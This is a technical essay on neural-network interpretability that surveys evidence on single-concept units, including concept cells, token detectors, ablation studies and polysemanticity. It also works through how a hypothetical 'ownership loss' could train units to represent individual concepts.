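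In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported something close to a unit for a single concept. They showed roughly a hundred pictures to each of several epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains. One cell fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another fired for pictures of Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and for her written name. These "concept cells" have high purity, at least over the hundred or so pictures tested. But their exclusivity must be low, because the researchers sampled only about a thousand cells. If only one cell in the whole brain had responded to Jennifer Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it.

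Barrett, Morcos and Macke point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) that several studies found clearly tuned cells to be fairly uncommon. The studies also found that cells with ambiguous tuning often contain a lot of information about the task, especially as a population.

The best-known artificial example is the sentiment neuron. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, without using any sentiment labels. When they then fitted a sparse classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified about 92.3 percent of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all the units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text made the text positive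 or negative.

In the same year Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which compares every unit of an image network with a long list of concepts. They used pictures in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, then divided the area these shared with a concept's outlines by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to share only about 8 percent of their area to pass it. A control experiment gave more convincing evidence. When they rotated a layer's axes at random, which preserves all the information in it, far fewer concepts had a detector. The alignment between units and concepts was therefore a product of training and not a property of any set of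 axes.

Gurnee and colleagues extended this kind of survey to language models in 2023 with sparse probing. They trained probes limited to a few units, sometimes one, to predict more than a hundred labelled properties in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found middle-layer units that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as the text being in French, while many compound words were represented in the early layers by combinations of polysemantic units. A successful one-unit probe shows that the unit is enough to predict the concept, but a dozen other units might predict it equally well.

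### Units that detect words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for units that represent the simplest concept, the identity of the current token. They studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Its feed-forward layers use ReLU, so at each token a unit is either active or exactly zero. A unit qualified as a token detector if it passed three steps:

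1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95 percent of its firings.
2. Of these tokens, only those on which the unit fires at least 95 percent of the time count as covered.
3. The covered tokens together still account for at least 95 percent of its firings.

The largest model has 5,351 such units, about 0.2 percent of its feed-forward units (64 layers with 36,864 units each). Most of the detectors respond to several forms of one word. One fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", and another on "he", "him" and "himself". A unit that responds equally to four forms has a purity of 25 percent for each if the response matrix has a separate column for every form, but 100 percent if it has one column for the whole word.

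The criterion counts firings, so a detector of a common token can pass it even if its purity is low. Suppose a text has 5 million tokens, about as many as Voita and colleagues used, and 5 percent of them are "the". A unit fires on every "the" and on 500 rare tokens that occur 20 times each. "The" accounts for 250,000 of its 260,000 firings, or 96 percent, so the unit passes as a detector of "the". If its activation is the same on all 501 distinct tokens, its purity for "the" is only 0.2 percent. The word families that Voita and colleagues show suggest that most of their detectors are more selective than this, but the threshold alone doesn't ensure it.

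Together, the detectors in the largest model cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. No single layer covers more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers don't. This split between layers is the closest the study comes to measuring exclusivity, but it falls short because a token counts as covered if it has a detector, however strongly other units respond to it.

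More than 80 percent of these detectors make the tokens that activate them less likely to be predicted next. Voita and colleagues found this by comparing each detector's writing weights with the vocabulary. The unit for "weather", for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. A language model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one, and these units remove information that is no longer useful for that prediction. Ablating a detector would therefore tend to leave more of the token's identity in the model's hidden state, whereas one would expect removing a concept's owner to leave less.

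Nearly all of this applies to the first half of the network. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the units never fired across more than 20 million tokens of text, and many of the rest were specialised. In the second half, all the units were active. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent shallow patterns, such as words and short phrases, which are few enough for each to have a unit, while later layers represent fine-grained meanings, which far outnumber the units. The French unit that Gurnee and colleagues found is in a middle layer, but it fits this account because a model needs only a few units to tell languages apart.

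### Units for programming constructs

A unit that activates on the word "for" in a program might represent the word itself or the concept of a loop. These can be separated in code because the same word can also appear in a comment or a quoted string, and a parser can determine exactly which use each one is.

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) used this contrast on a small Python model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model's architecture makes most entries of a layer's output exactly zero, so it isn't an ordinary network. Wilam also examined the 2,048 entries of that output rather than the units inside the layer. Still, nobody trained the model to give particular constructs their own entries, so any entry that does represent a single construct arose without an ownership loss.

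Wilam paired syntactic constructs, such as an import, with built-in names, such as `print`, and generated 50 short programs for each of 1,276 pairs. These are less than half of the 2,709 possible combinations of his 43 constructs and 63 names, although he describes them as all the combinations. For each construct, he kept the entries that were consistently active, whichever built-in name appeared with it. He then removed those that were also active when the construct's keyword appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name.

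His main result is that 62.5 percent of the most active entries in one layer (10 of 16, across six constructs) respond to the construct and not just to its keyword. For 18 more complex constructs the count was 32 of 55, and for the built-in names it was 0 of 36. With the lowest activation threshold, the average for syntactic constructs was at most 8.3 percent.

These entries may not be specific to single constructs either. In one layer, clustering grouped together the sets of construct-only entries for `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`, although importing a library and leaving a loop have little in common. All six are one-line statements with no body, so some of the entries may represent that property. Wilam did no ablations, so it is also unknown whether the model uses these entries.

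The approach is more developed in Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which examines an ordinary model, OpenCoder-1.5B, with 147,456 feed-forward units. For each unit he took its activation x at the keyword and restated it relative to ordinary code:

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the unit's mean and standard deviation at similar positions in ordinary code. The unit's score for a construct is its mean z when the keyword has its grammatical role, minus its mean z when the same keyword appears elsewhere. The construct's "carriers" are the 7,373 units (5 percent) with the highest scores.

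This makes it possible to ask how many carriers two constructs share. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 5 percent. The ceiling is below 100 percent because the scores vary with the choice of prompts, so Wilam generated every set of prompts twice and measured how far the two resulting lists of carriers agreed. For the `for` loop he found these overlaps:

| Sets of carriers compared | Overlap |
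|---|---|
| The same loop, with two sets of prompts | 0.872 |
| A loop at the start of a line and an indented loop | 0.494 |
| A loop and the `for` inside a comprehension | 0.250 to 0.266 |
| Two random sets | 0.050 |

The second-to-last comparison keeps the keyword but changes its role, because a comprehension is a one-line expression that builds a list or similar object. The comparison above it keeps the role but changes the token, because the tokenizer treats "for" with and without a preceding space as two unrelated tokens. Its ceiling is slightly lower, about 0.84, because each set comes from fewer prompts. The carriers depend on both the token and its role. If a single group of units represented "loop", changing the leading space would not change the carriers.

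The method can't discover an owner, because it always returns 7,373 carriers for a construct, even if the network relies almost entirely on one unit. But the distribution of the carriers is evidence against ownership. An average unit is a carrier for about 8.5 of the 169 constructs. Carriers of the `for` loop are up to five times as common as chance would predict among units that carry many constructs, and they occur in all 24 layers.

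The carriers matter to the model's predictions. For 16 constructs, Wilam could measure the loss at positions where the grammar determines the next token. At the end of the main training phase, setting the carriers to zero raised this loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing a random set of the same size, which corresponds to reducing the probability of the correct token by about a third. For `try` the difference was 5.95, a reduction by a factor of almost 400. However, which units count as carriers depends on how one defines ordinary activation. When Wilam used coarser categories of position, the typical overlap with his original lists fell to between 0.73 and 0.87. He has also tested only one model and one programming language.

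Other work suggests that far fewer units can be enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward units as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They traced circuits, which are groups of connected components that together perform a task. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of units represented individual steps such as "map the city to its state", and changing those units changed the answer. These results are a strong argument for working with units directly. But a circuit of 100 units for one grammatical rule is still a small distributed code, and tracing a circuit for one task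 doesn't show what else its units do.

### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of whether networks rely on their selective units, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then removed the unit and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. In convolutional networks, which apply each unit at every location in the image, they removed the unit's whole map of responses.

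Removing the selective units did not do the most damage, as it would have if the network relied on them. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues even found a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. As they removed more units, networks that had memorised their training data lost accuracy sooner than networks that generalised to new images. They concluded that selective units "may not be necessary for strong network performance".

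Overall accuracy is a questionable measure of damage because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every picture of one class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore looked at each class separately. It confirmed that removing one unit does little damage on average, but found that a unit's selectivity predicts damage to specific classes reasonably well.

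Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, measured the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest fall in accuracy for any class. It was significant but only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on a unit, and a researcher who wants to know about a particular unit has to test it.

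Redundancy makes even a class-by-class result hard to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which Amjad and colleagues found the same weak relationship when they removed one unit at a time. When they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. The results probably differed because several units carried the same information. The 2020 paper also notes that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network had to learn selective units. Testing that requires changing selectivity during training.

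*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that experiments on language tasks gave similar results. The sentiment neuron, the most famous single-concept unit in a language model, has low exclusivity. Its activation summarises the sentiment of a review very well, but so do the other 4,095 units together. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the units available to a sentiment classifier, and the classifier did about as well as before. They also found that 100 randomly chosen units could predict sentiment better than the neuron alone. However, they removed it only from the classifier's input, after the network had already used it to process the text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the network itself depends on it.

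### Relearning a removed concept

If a concept were represented only in certain units, removing those units might have a lasting effect. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small language models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all units by how much their mean activation on place names differed from their mean on other words, pruned the top half by permanently setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the original task.

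The table gives the F1 score on all types of names:

| Model and units pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after pruning, but regained most of it in two epochs of retraining (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Before pruning, the units most associated with place names were most common in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers closer to the input. The units that came to respond to place names had often responded to related concepts before. One had originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it still responded to "Bronze"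 and "Egyptian", but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

This experiment is weaker evidence about concept units than it first appears. Removing half of a network's units is a very large intervention, and in DistilGPT2, removing a random half did far more damage than removing the half that Lo and colleagues had selected. The selected units were therefore less important to the task than average, and the model had little of the concept to relearn. DistilGPT2 also performed better after retraining than it had before the removal, so the retraining was partly additional training that the original model had never had.

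The DistilBERT result shows that a network can quickly rebuild a lost ability when that ability still helps it fit the training data. So even if a concept had its own unit, removing that unit would not keep the concept out of a model later trained on related text.

### Changing units instead of removing them

Harada and Hamada ranked questionnaire statements by activation to find units for personality traits, and also tried to use those units to control Llama 3 8B. They gave the model a statement and asked which trait the statement described. To push the model towards a trait, they set that trait's units to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about it, and the correct trait's units to the 1st percentile of their activations on other statements.

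They first measured the effect on a probe that predicts the trait from the model's internal state. When they changed the top 30 percent of units in layer 16, the prediction switched to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of trials for some traits, and rarely to a third trait. Raising the activations of the intended trait's units was enough to cause a fairly clean switch. Lowering those of the correct trait's units alone mostly spread the predictions across the other traits.

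The model's own answers were harder to control. Changing units in layer 16 alone had almost no effect on them. When Harada and Hamada changed the top 30 percent of units across the whole model, about 138,000 units, the success rate was around 50 percent at best. Attempts to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality" led to other traits about as often as to the intended one, and many of the answers were "Extraversion".

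Harada and Hamada attribute this to shared units, since the most selective units for extraversion overlap more than is typical with those for other traits. Some sharing is unavoidable when five sets each contain 30 percent of the units, because the average unit then belongs to 1.5 sets. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because sets of the same relative size in layer 16 moved the probe with little spillover. A probe uses whatever direction best separates the traits, whereas the model's answer depends on many later computations that the intervention doesn't directly control. The fact that units predict a concept, or even control a probe for it, is therefore poor evidence that they will control behaviour.

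### Why one unit responds to several concepts

Polysemantic units are usually explained by the network having fewer units than concepts to represent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main cause, and Voita and colleagues also use it to explain the difference between early and late layers. On this view, the concepts that share a unit need not be related, and should mostly be ones that seldom occur together.

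A shortage of units can't explain every polysemantic unit. Many units in the early layers of OPT never fire on ordinary text, so these layers have spare units, unless the silent ones respond only to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Haider and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic units in networks with more units than concepts. If a unit's random starting weights make it similarly responsive to two concepts, training can strengthen both responses. An ownership loss would easily separate these concepts, because the network has enough units to give each concept its own.

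Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that some polysemantic units perform a useful computation on related concepts. For example, a unit that responds to both "late" and "party" might represent their combined meaning, since being late to a party is fashionable but being late to a meeting means something different.

A single unit can compute such a combination. Suppose "late" and "party" each add 1 to a unit's weighted sum when present, and the unit subtracts 1 before applying ReLU. Its activation is 0 for either word alone and 1 for both together. In a response matrix with separate columns for "late" and "party", the unit has a positive entry in each and looks polysemantic. If the matrix instead had a column for "late to a party", the unit would be a perfect detector of it. Training the unit to respond to only one of the words would stop it from computing the combination.

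But the same response could arise by accident. If a network stored two unrelated concepts in one unit and used a negative offset to suppress interference, the unit would also respond disproportionately when both were present. Removing the unit would distinguish the two explanations. If the unit computes something useful, predictions should get worse especially where the concepts occur together. If the concepts merely share the unit, its response to both together is an error, and removing it should make predictions worse where either concept occurs alone.

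Claflin's evidence doesn't include such a test, because it concerns sparse autoencoder features rather than units. He trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained another model to predict what the autoencoder had missed, using single features and products of pairs of features. This second model reduced the error by about 23 percent and left the rest unexplained. Single features supplied 95.5 percent of its correction, and the products supplied 4.5 percent.

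Claflin also changed one component of this second model and measured the effect on formal and casual words with strong or weak emotion. The effect on emotional words depended on their formality (p = 0.027), as one would expect if the component combined the two properties. He had picked this component from 7,500 candidates because it was the most sensitive to this design, so the result is weak evidence of how common such combinations are.

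Evidence from actual units is mixed on why they combine concepts. Wilam found that constructs from different categories shared the most carriers when they did the same job, such as the `del` statement and the built-in function `delattr`. This suggests that units combine related concepts more often than they would if a shortage of space were the only cause. But the names in these pairs are also spelled alike, which could explain part of the overlap. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, four unrelated kinds of text activate one unit, and a shortage of space explains this much more easily than any useful computation does.

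### Different concepts at different activations

A unit can respond to several concepts and still distinguish them if each produces a different level of activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides the activations of a unit in an image network into eight equal ranges between zero and the maximum, and records which classes of pictures fall into each. One unit responds to dogs at lower activations and to snow at the highest. Methods that examine only the strongest activations label it as a snow unit and miss its response to dogs.

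Haider and colleagues generalise this into a method called NeuronLens. They recorded unit activations in several language models on labelled texts, such as news articles on four topics. Each unit's activations for a given topic roughly followed a bell curve, and in the units that responded most strongly, the curves for different topics had different centres. The curves were fairly well separated in some units and overlapped completely in others.

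To erase a concept, NeuronLens sets a unit to zero only if its activation lies within

μ ± 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on the concept to be erased. For a normal distribution this range contains 98.8 percent of the target's activations, so the damage to the target is almost the same as with ordinary ablation. The benefit depends on the distance between the curves. If another concept has the same spread and its mean is five standard deviations away, only 0.6 percent of its activations fall in the range. At three standard deviations it is 31 percent, and at one it is 93 percent, in which case the method hardly differs from zeroing the unit everywhere.

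In GPT-2, ablation with ranges lowered accuracy on other categories much less than ordinary ablation did. In the test with the most categories, 14 types of encyclopedia article, zeroing half of the units in one layer lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and by an average of 15 on the others. With ranges, accuracy fell by 78 points on the target and 1.5 on the others. On news topics, using ranges reduced the fall in accuracy on the other topics from 15.5 to 6.3 points, but the model's confidence in its correct answers on those topics fell more than with ordinary ablation.

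Haider and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the basic element of interpretation is the range and not the unit. They examined coordinates of the hidden state, where each value is a sum of contributions from many earlier units. One would expect such sums to form bell curves with different centres even if no part of the network responds specifically to a particular range. The next layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight, so a mid-scale value can't have an effect of its own unless later units combine it with other information or apply suitable offsets.

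The method also helped much less in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing one category of encyclopedia article in that model lowered accuracy on the other categories by 91 percentage points with ordinary ablation and by 66 points with ranges.

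## How does an ownership loss work?

"Ownership loss" is a descriptive name. No published paper appears to define a loss under it, so there is no standard formula. The versions below follow from the definitions of purity and exclusivity, and they all have the same outline:

L = L_task + λ L_own

Training lowers the sum L_task + λ L_own. L_task is the network's ordinary loss, L_own is a score that falls as units come closer to owning concepts, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of L_own. Training may therefore make predictions worse when this lowers λ L_own by more than it raises L_task.

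### Estimating the response matrix during training

The ownership term depends on the response matrix, which changes whenever training changes the weights. Training therefore has to estimate the matrix again from each batch, the group of texts that the network processes between two updates:

â(u,c) = (1/n_c) Σ max(0, h_u(t))

The sum is over the n_c tokens in the batch where concept c is present, and h_u(t) is the activation of unit u at token t.

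The formula fails for any concept that is missing from the batch, which happens constantly if every token in the vocabulary counts as a concept. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of the small GPT-2 on batches of 16 passages with 2,048 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens per batch. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so at least 17,489 are missing from any batch. The loss can skip the missing concepts, or it can use a running average of the estimates from many batches. But only the newest batch's estimate depends on the current weights. If that estimate makes up 1 percent of the average, the gradient is about a hundred times smaller, and λ has to be larger to compensate.

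The matrix is also very large. With a row for each feed-forward unit and a column for each token, it would have about 1.85 billion entries, while Oskin's models have 125 million parameters. Even the matrix for one layer would have 154 million entries. A practical loss therefore needs a shorter list of concepts or a random sample of columns at each step.

### Turning responses into a loss

Dividing each entry by its column total gives the exclusivity E(u,c), and dividing it by its row total gives the purity P(u,c). If the designer has chosen a unit o(c) as the owner of each concept, the loss can be a cross-entropy on both shares:

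L_own = −(1/C) Σ_c [ln E(o(c),c) + ln P(o(c),c)]

C is the number of concepts. Each logarithm is zero when the share is 100 percent, and its negative grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Since −ln 0.8 is about 0.22, any concept whose two terms add up to less than 0.22 has an owner at the 80 percent threshold. An average below 0.22 doesn't guarantee that every concept has an owner, because low values for many concepts can offset high values for a few.

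If the designer hasn't chosen owners, the loss can instead reward any concentrated column, whichever unit it favours. The usual measure is entropy:

H_c = −Σ_u E(u,c) ln E(u,c)

H_c is zero when one unit carries the whole response to concept c, and highest when all units carry equal parts. A loss that sums H_c over the columns is concept-centric, because it concentrates the response to each concept in one unit. Applying the same formula to purity along the rows gives a unit-centric loss, which concentrates each unit's response on one concept, and that concept tends to be a frequent token.

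The advantage of fixed owners is that the designer knows in advance which unit to read for each concept. With emergent owners, the network's starting weights and the task influence which unit comes to represent each concept, so someone has to identify the units after training.

Ordinary units are far from the minimum of either loss. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin measured how strongly units in his baseline model respond to 512 common tokens. After he subtracted each unit's median response, the typical unit's remaining response was spread about as widely as if it were divided equally among 115 tokens. The eight tokens with the strongest responses accounted for only 18 percent of the total.

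In Bricken and colleagues' toy model with four features, a unit that fires on two features has a task loss 0.13 lower than a unit that fires on one. Its row entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, while that of the one-feature unit is zero. For the one-feature unit to have the lower total loss, λ must therefore be above 0.13/0.69, or about 0.19. This threshold depends on the scale of each term, so it doesn't carry over to other losses. In one of his models, Oskin uses three auxiliary terms at once, two with a coefficient of 0.003 and one with a coefficient of 3.

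### One gradient step

The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss rises when that activation rises. Training moves each activation in the opposite direction. For one concept with column total S, the exclusivity part of the fixed-owner loss has these gradients:

- for the owner, with activation a: 1/S − 1/a, which is never positive
- for every rival: 1/S, which is always positive

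In the invented layer from earlier, "the" produces activations of 2, 6 and 0 in the three units, so S is 8. If the designer makes unit 1 the owner, its gradient is 1/8 − 1/2 = −0.375 and unit 2's is 0.125. Training therefore raises unit 1's response and lowers unit 2's.

The entropy loss does the reverse. Its gradient for a unit with share E is

−(ln E + H) / S

and the unit's activation rises only if its share is above e^(−H). Here H is 0.56, which makes the threshold 57 percent. Unit 2 has 75 percent of the column, so its response to "the" rises further, while unit 1's falls. The entropy loss amplifies whatever lead exists at the start, even if the lead comes from random starting weights. If two units share the response equally, the gradient is exactly zero and nothing changes until some other influence separates them.

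To get from activations to weights, training multiplies the gradient by the vector that reached the unit. Suppose "the" always arrives as (2, 1), unit 1 has the reading weights (1.2, −0.4) and unit 2 has (3.5, −1). With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no task loss, one step has this effect:

| | Before | After, with unit 1 as fixed owner | After, with the entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's activation on "the" | 2 | 2.19 | 1.95 |
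| Unit 2's activation on "the" | 6 | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Unit 1's exclusivity | 25% | 26.9% | 24.5% |

The step with a fixed owner also brings unit 1 closer to firing on "Paris". The input vector for "Paris" is (1, 4), which at first gives the unit a weighted sum of −0.4 and an activation of zero. The update adds 0.0375 × (2, 1) to the unit's reading weights. This raises the sum for "Paris" to −0.175, because the vectors for "the" and "Paris" partly point the same way. After a second step the sum is about 0.03, and the unit begins to fire on "Paris". So a loss that rewards only exclusivity can reduce a unit's purity. The purity part of the loss counteracts the unwanted response, but only once it has appeared.

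Unit 3 outputs zero on "the", and neither loss can change that, because ReLU is flat below zero and no gradient reaches the unit's weights from that token. If the designer had made unit 3 the owner, its share would be zero, the loss would be infinite, and training could not reduce it. One remedy is to compute the loss from a smoothed version of ReLU, such as softplus, which is never exactly zero or flat.

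In real training, the task loss also contributes a gradient. Unit 2's response to "the" stops falling when reducing it further would raise L_task as fast as it would lower λ L_own. If the network's predictions depend on that response, "the" may end up without an owner.

### When several concepts have the same winner

A concept-centric loss can reach its lowest possible value without producing a single owner. Suppose two units respond to two concepts like this:

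| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Unit 1 is the clear winner of both columns, with an exclusivity of 90 percent in each, but its purity is only 50 percent. The entropy loss raises unit 1's share of both columns to 100 percent and lowers unit 2's to zero. The loss and coverage are then both zero. The invented three-unit layer would develop the same problem, because unit 2 has the largest share of both "the" (75 percent) and number words (80 percent).

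Adding the row entropy to the loss doesn't reliably fix this. Unit 1 responds equally to A and B, so the gradient of its row entropy is zero, while the column entropy is still removing unit 2's responses. Once unit 2 stops responding, if unit 1 responds slightly more to A than to B, that difference can grow until unit 1 stops responding to B. Unit 1 then owns A, but no unit responds to B. If the loss skips empty columns, it is again zero, with a coverage of one half. The task loss might prevent this, but only if the network needs this layer to represent B.

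A unit-centric loss has the opposite weakness because it lets many units become selective for the same concept. Oskin found an example of such duplication in a collapsed model with no ownership loss. The model scored 16.9 times its chance level on a measure of how strongly each unit's response is concentrated on its best name, but its 1,536 units had only nine distinct names.

One can penalise shared units directly:

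L_share = Σ_u Σ_{c<d} E(u,c) E(u,d)

For each unit and each pair of concepts, the penalty multiplies the unit's share of one concept by its share of the other, then adds up all the products. In the two-unit example, one unit has a 0.9 share of each concept and the other has a 0.1 share of each, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It would be zero if each unit carried only one of the concepts.

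The penalty needs enough weight to overcome the entropy loss. Moving a little of B's share from unit 1 to unit 2 raises B's entropy at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The move therefore reduces the total loss only if the penalty's weight is more than about 2.75 times that of the entropy term. Above that weight, both concepts move towards an even split between the units, where any small difference between them sends them to different units. If unit 1 already has 99 percent of both columns, the required weight rises to about 4.7 times that of the entropy term, and it keeps rising as unit 2's shares approach zero. The penalty therefore has to start early, before the entropy loss has pushed the other units' shares close to zero.

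The decorrelation penalty in Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* addresses a different fault. It discourages units from firing at the same time, which works against duplicate units, but it would not penalize one unit that responds to two concepts by itself.

### Assigning a different unit to each concept

A stricter remedy is to choose all the owners together under the rule that no unit may have more than one concept. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, finds the assignment with the highest total score. With exclusivity as the score, the three-unit layer has these options:

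| | "the" | number words | city names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 80% | 0% |
| Unit 3 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The best assignment gives "the" to unit 1, number words to unit 2 and city names to unit 3, for a total of 205 points. Unit 2 has a larger share of "the" than unit 1 does, but assigning "the" to unit 2 would leave number words with a poor owner and limit the total to 175.

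The assignment supplies the owners o(c) for the cross-entropy loss. In the two-unit example, both assignments have the same total, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. If unit 2 gets concept B, the exclusivity gradient for its response to B is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. This is about 80 times as strong as the gradient that raises unit 1's response to A, so training quickly breaks the deadlock.

The number of steps needed to assign concepts to units grows with the cube of the number of units. It is about 29 billion for a layer of 3,072 units and 50 trillion for all 36,864 feed-forward units of a small GPT-2, so training would have to reuse each assignment for many updates. Whenever a concept changes owner, the network also loses some of the progress it made with the previous owner, so it makes sense to fix the assignment after an initial period.

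Sinkhorn's algorithm gives a softer result that is easier to compute. It takes a table of positive scores and rescales the rows to add up to 1, then the columns, then the rows again, until both conditions hold. Suppose unit 1 responds 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B, while unit 2 responds 0.1 and 0.2. The procedure assigns 60 percent of A to unit 1 and 60 percent of B to unit 2. Unit 1 responds more strongly to both concepts, but unit 2 gets most of B because it is stronger on B than on A relative to unit 1. Raising all the scores to the tenth power first increases both shares to 98 percent, which makes the assignment almost exclusive.

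The cross-entropy then uses these percentages as targets instead of a single owner. Identical columns are a problem here too. If unit 1 responds 0.9 to both concepts and unit 2 responds 0.1 to both, Sinkhorn's algorithm assigns half of each concept to each unit. Training on those targets would spread the concepts evenly across the units, so the scores need a little random noise to make one assignment better than the other.

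Training can also link tokens to concepts without giving any concept its own hidden unit. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) train language models to predict concepts as well as tokens. Each concept is a list of words that can replace one another in some context, such as "safety", "protection" and "security". A token can belong to several concepts, as the token for "safety" belongs to nine, and the method divides the token's probability equally among them. It calculates each concept's probability from the model's token predictions, so it doesn't require any individual unit to represent a concept.

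### More tokens than units

A one-to-one assignment can't cover the whole vocabulary of GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 tokens but only 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward units. Even if every unit owned a token, 13,393 tokens, or 27 percent of the vocabulary, would have no owner. A loss that acts on a single layer, with its 3,072 units, could cover at most 6 percent of the vocabulary.

Even with the attention value channels included, there are too few components for each token to have its own. Oskin counts 46,080 feed-forward units and value channels in his baseline, which has the same dimensions, and that is 4,177 fewer than the number of tokens. Using all of them to identify the current token would also leave none to represent syntax, topic or anything else about the context.

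Both entropy losses can fall to zero despite this shortage. The concept-centric form can do so when several tokens have the same winner, and the unit-centric form can do so when most tokens have no unit. A matching algorithm at least makes the limit explicit, because the designer has to decide which concepts to leave out.

### Lowering the loss without creating owners

A network can often satisfy an auxiliary loss in an easier way than its designer intended. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin added a term that rewarded the first half of a network for keeping its internal state at right angles to the directions the model uses to make its prediction. Six of eight training runs collapsed. His explanation is that discarding dimensions is the easiest way to satisfy the term.

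Ordinary tests can miss such damage. When Oskin pushed every layer towards the output directions instead, the models matched the baseline on perplexity and two benchmarks. But the part of the network that normally works away from those directions had dropped from about 25 effective dimensions to 14. Tests of an ownership loss therefore need to measure effective dimensions as well as prediction quality.

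The easiest way to game a loss based on raw activations is the change of scale described earlier, which leaves a ReLU layer's output unchanged. If training shrinks unit 2's activations by a factor of 100 this way, unit 1's exclusivity for "the" rises from 25 to 97 percent. Oskin points out the same weakness in a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, which is ineffective on an unbounded activation if the network can freely adjust its writing weights.

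His own activations are bounded between 0 and 1. This makes the trick harder but doesn't rule it out, since a rival unit could still combine very low activations with large writing weights. In *Through the Looking Glass*, he mentions units that use only the lowest seventh of their nominal range. A more direct remedy is to use the length of each unit's writing vector to put the response matrix on a common scale. Even then, the shares are only ratios, so an owner with a tiny response scores as well as one with a strong response if its rivals are proportionally weaker. The loss may therefore also need a minimum response.

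A rival unit can also encode a concept without having a positive entry in that concept's column. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on "the" and 1 on every other token. Its output identifies "the" perfectly, but its entry in the column for "the" is zero, so it doesn't affect the owner's exclusivity. Comparing each entry with the unit's average activation would detect the rival.

Negative activations cause a similar problem, because the response matrix counts them as zero. In many recent models, the feed-forward layer multiplies two sets of numbers, and the product can have either sign. Oskin found that, among the components that contribute most to a prediction, 48 percent had negative values in Llama-3.2-1B and 47 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with none in GPT-2. An ownership loss for the recent models would have to use absolute values, or treat a unit's positive and negative activations as separate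 detectors.

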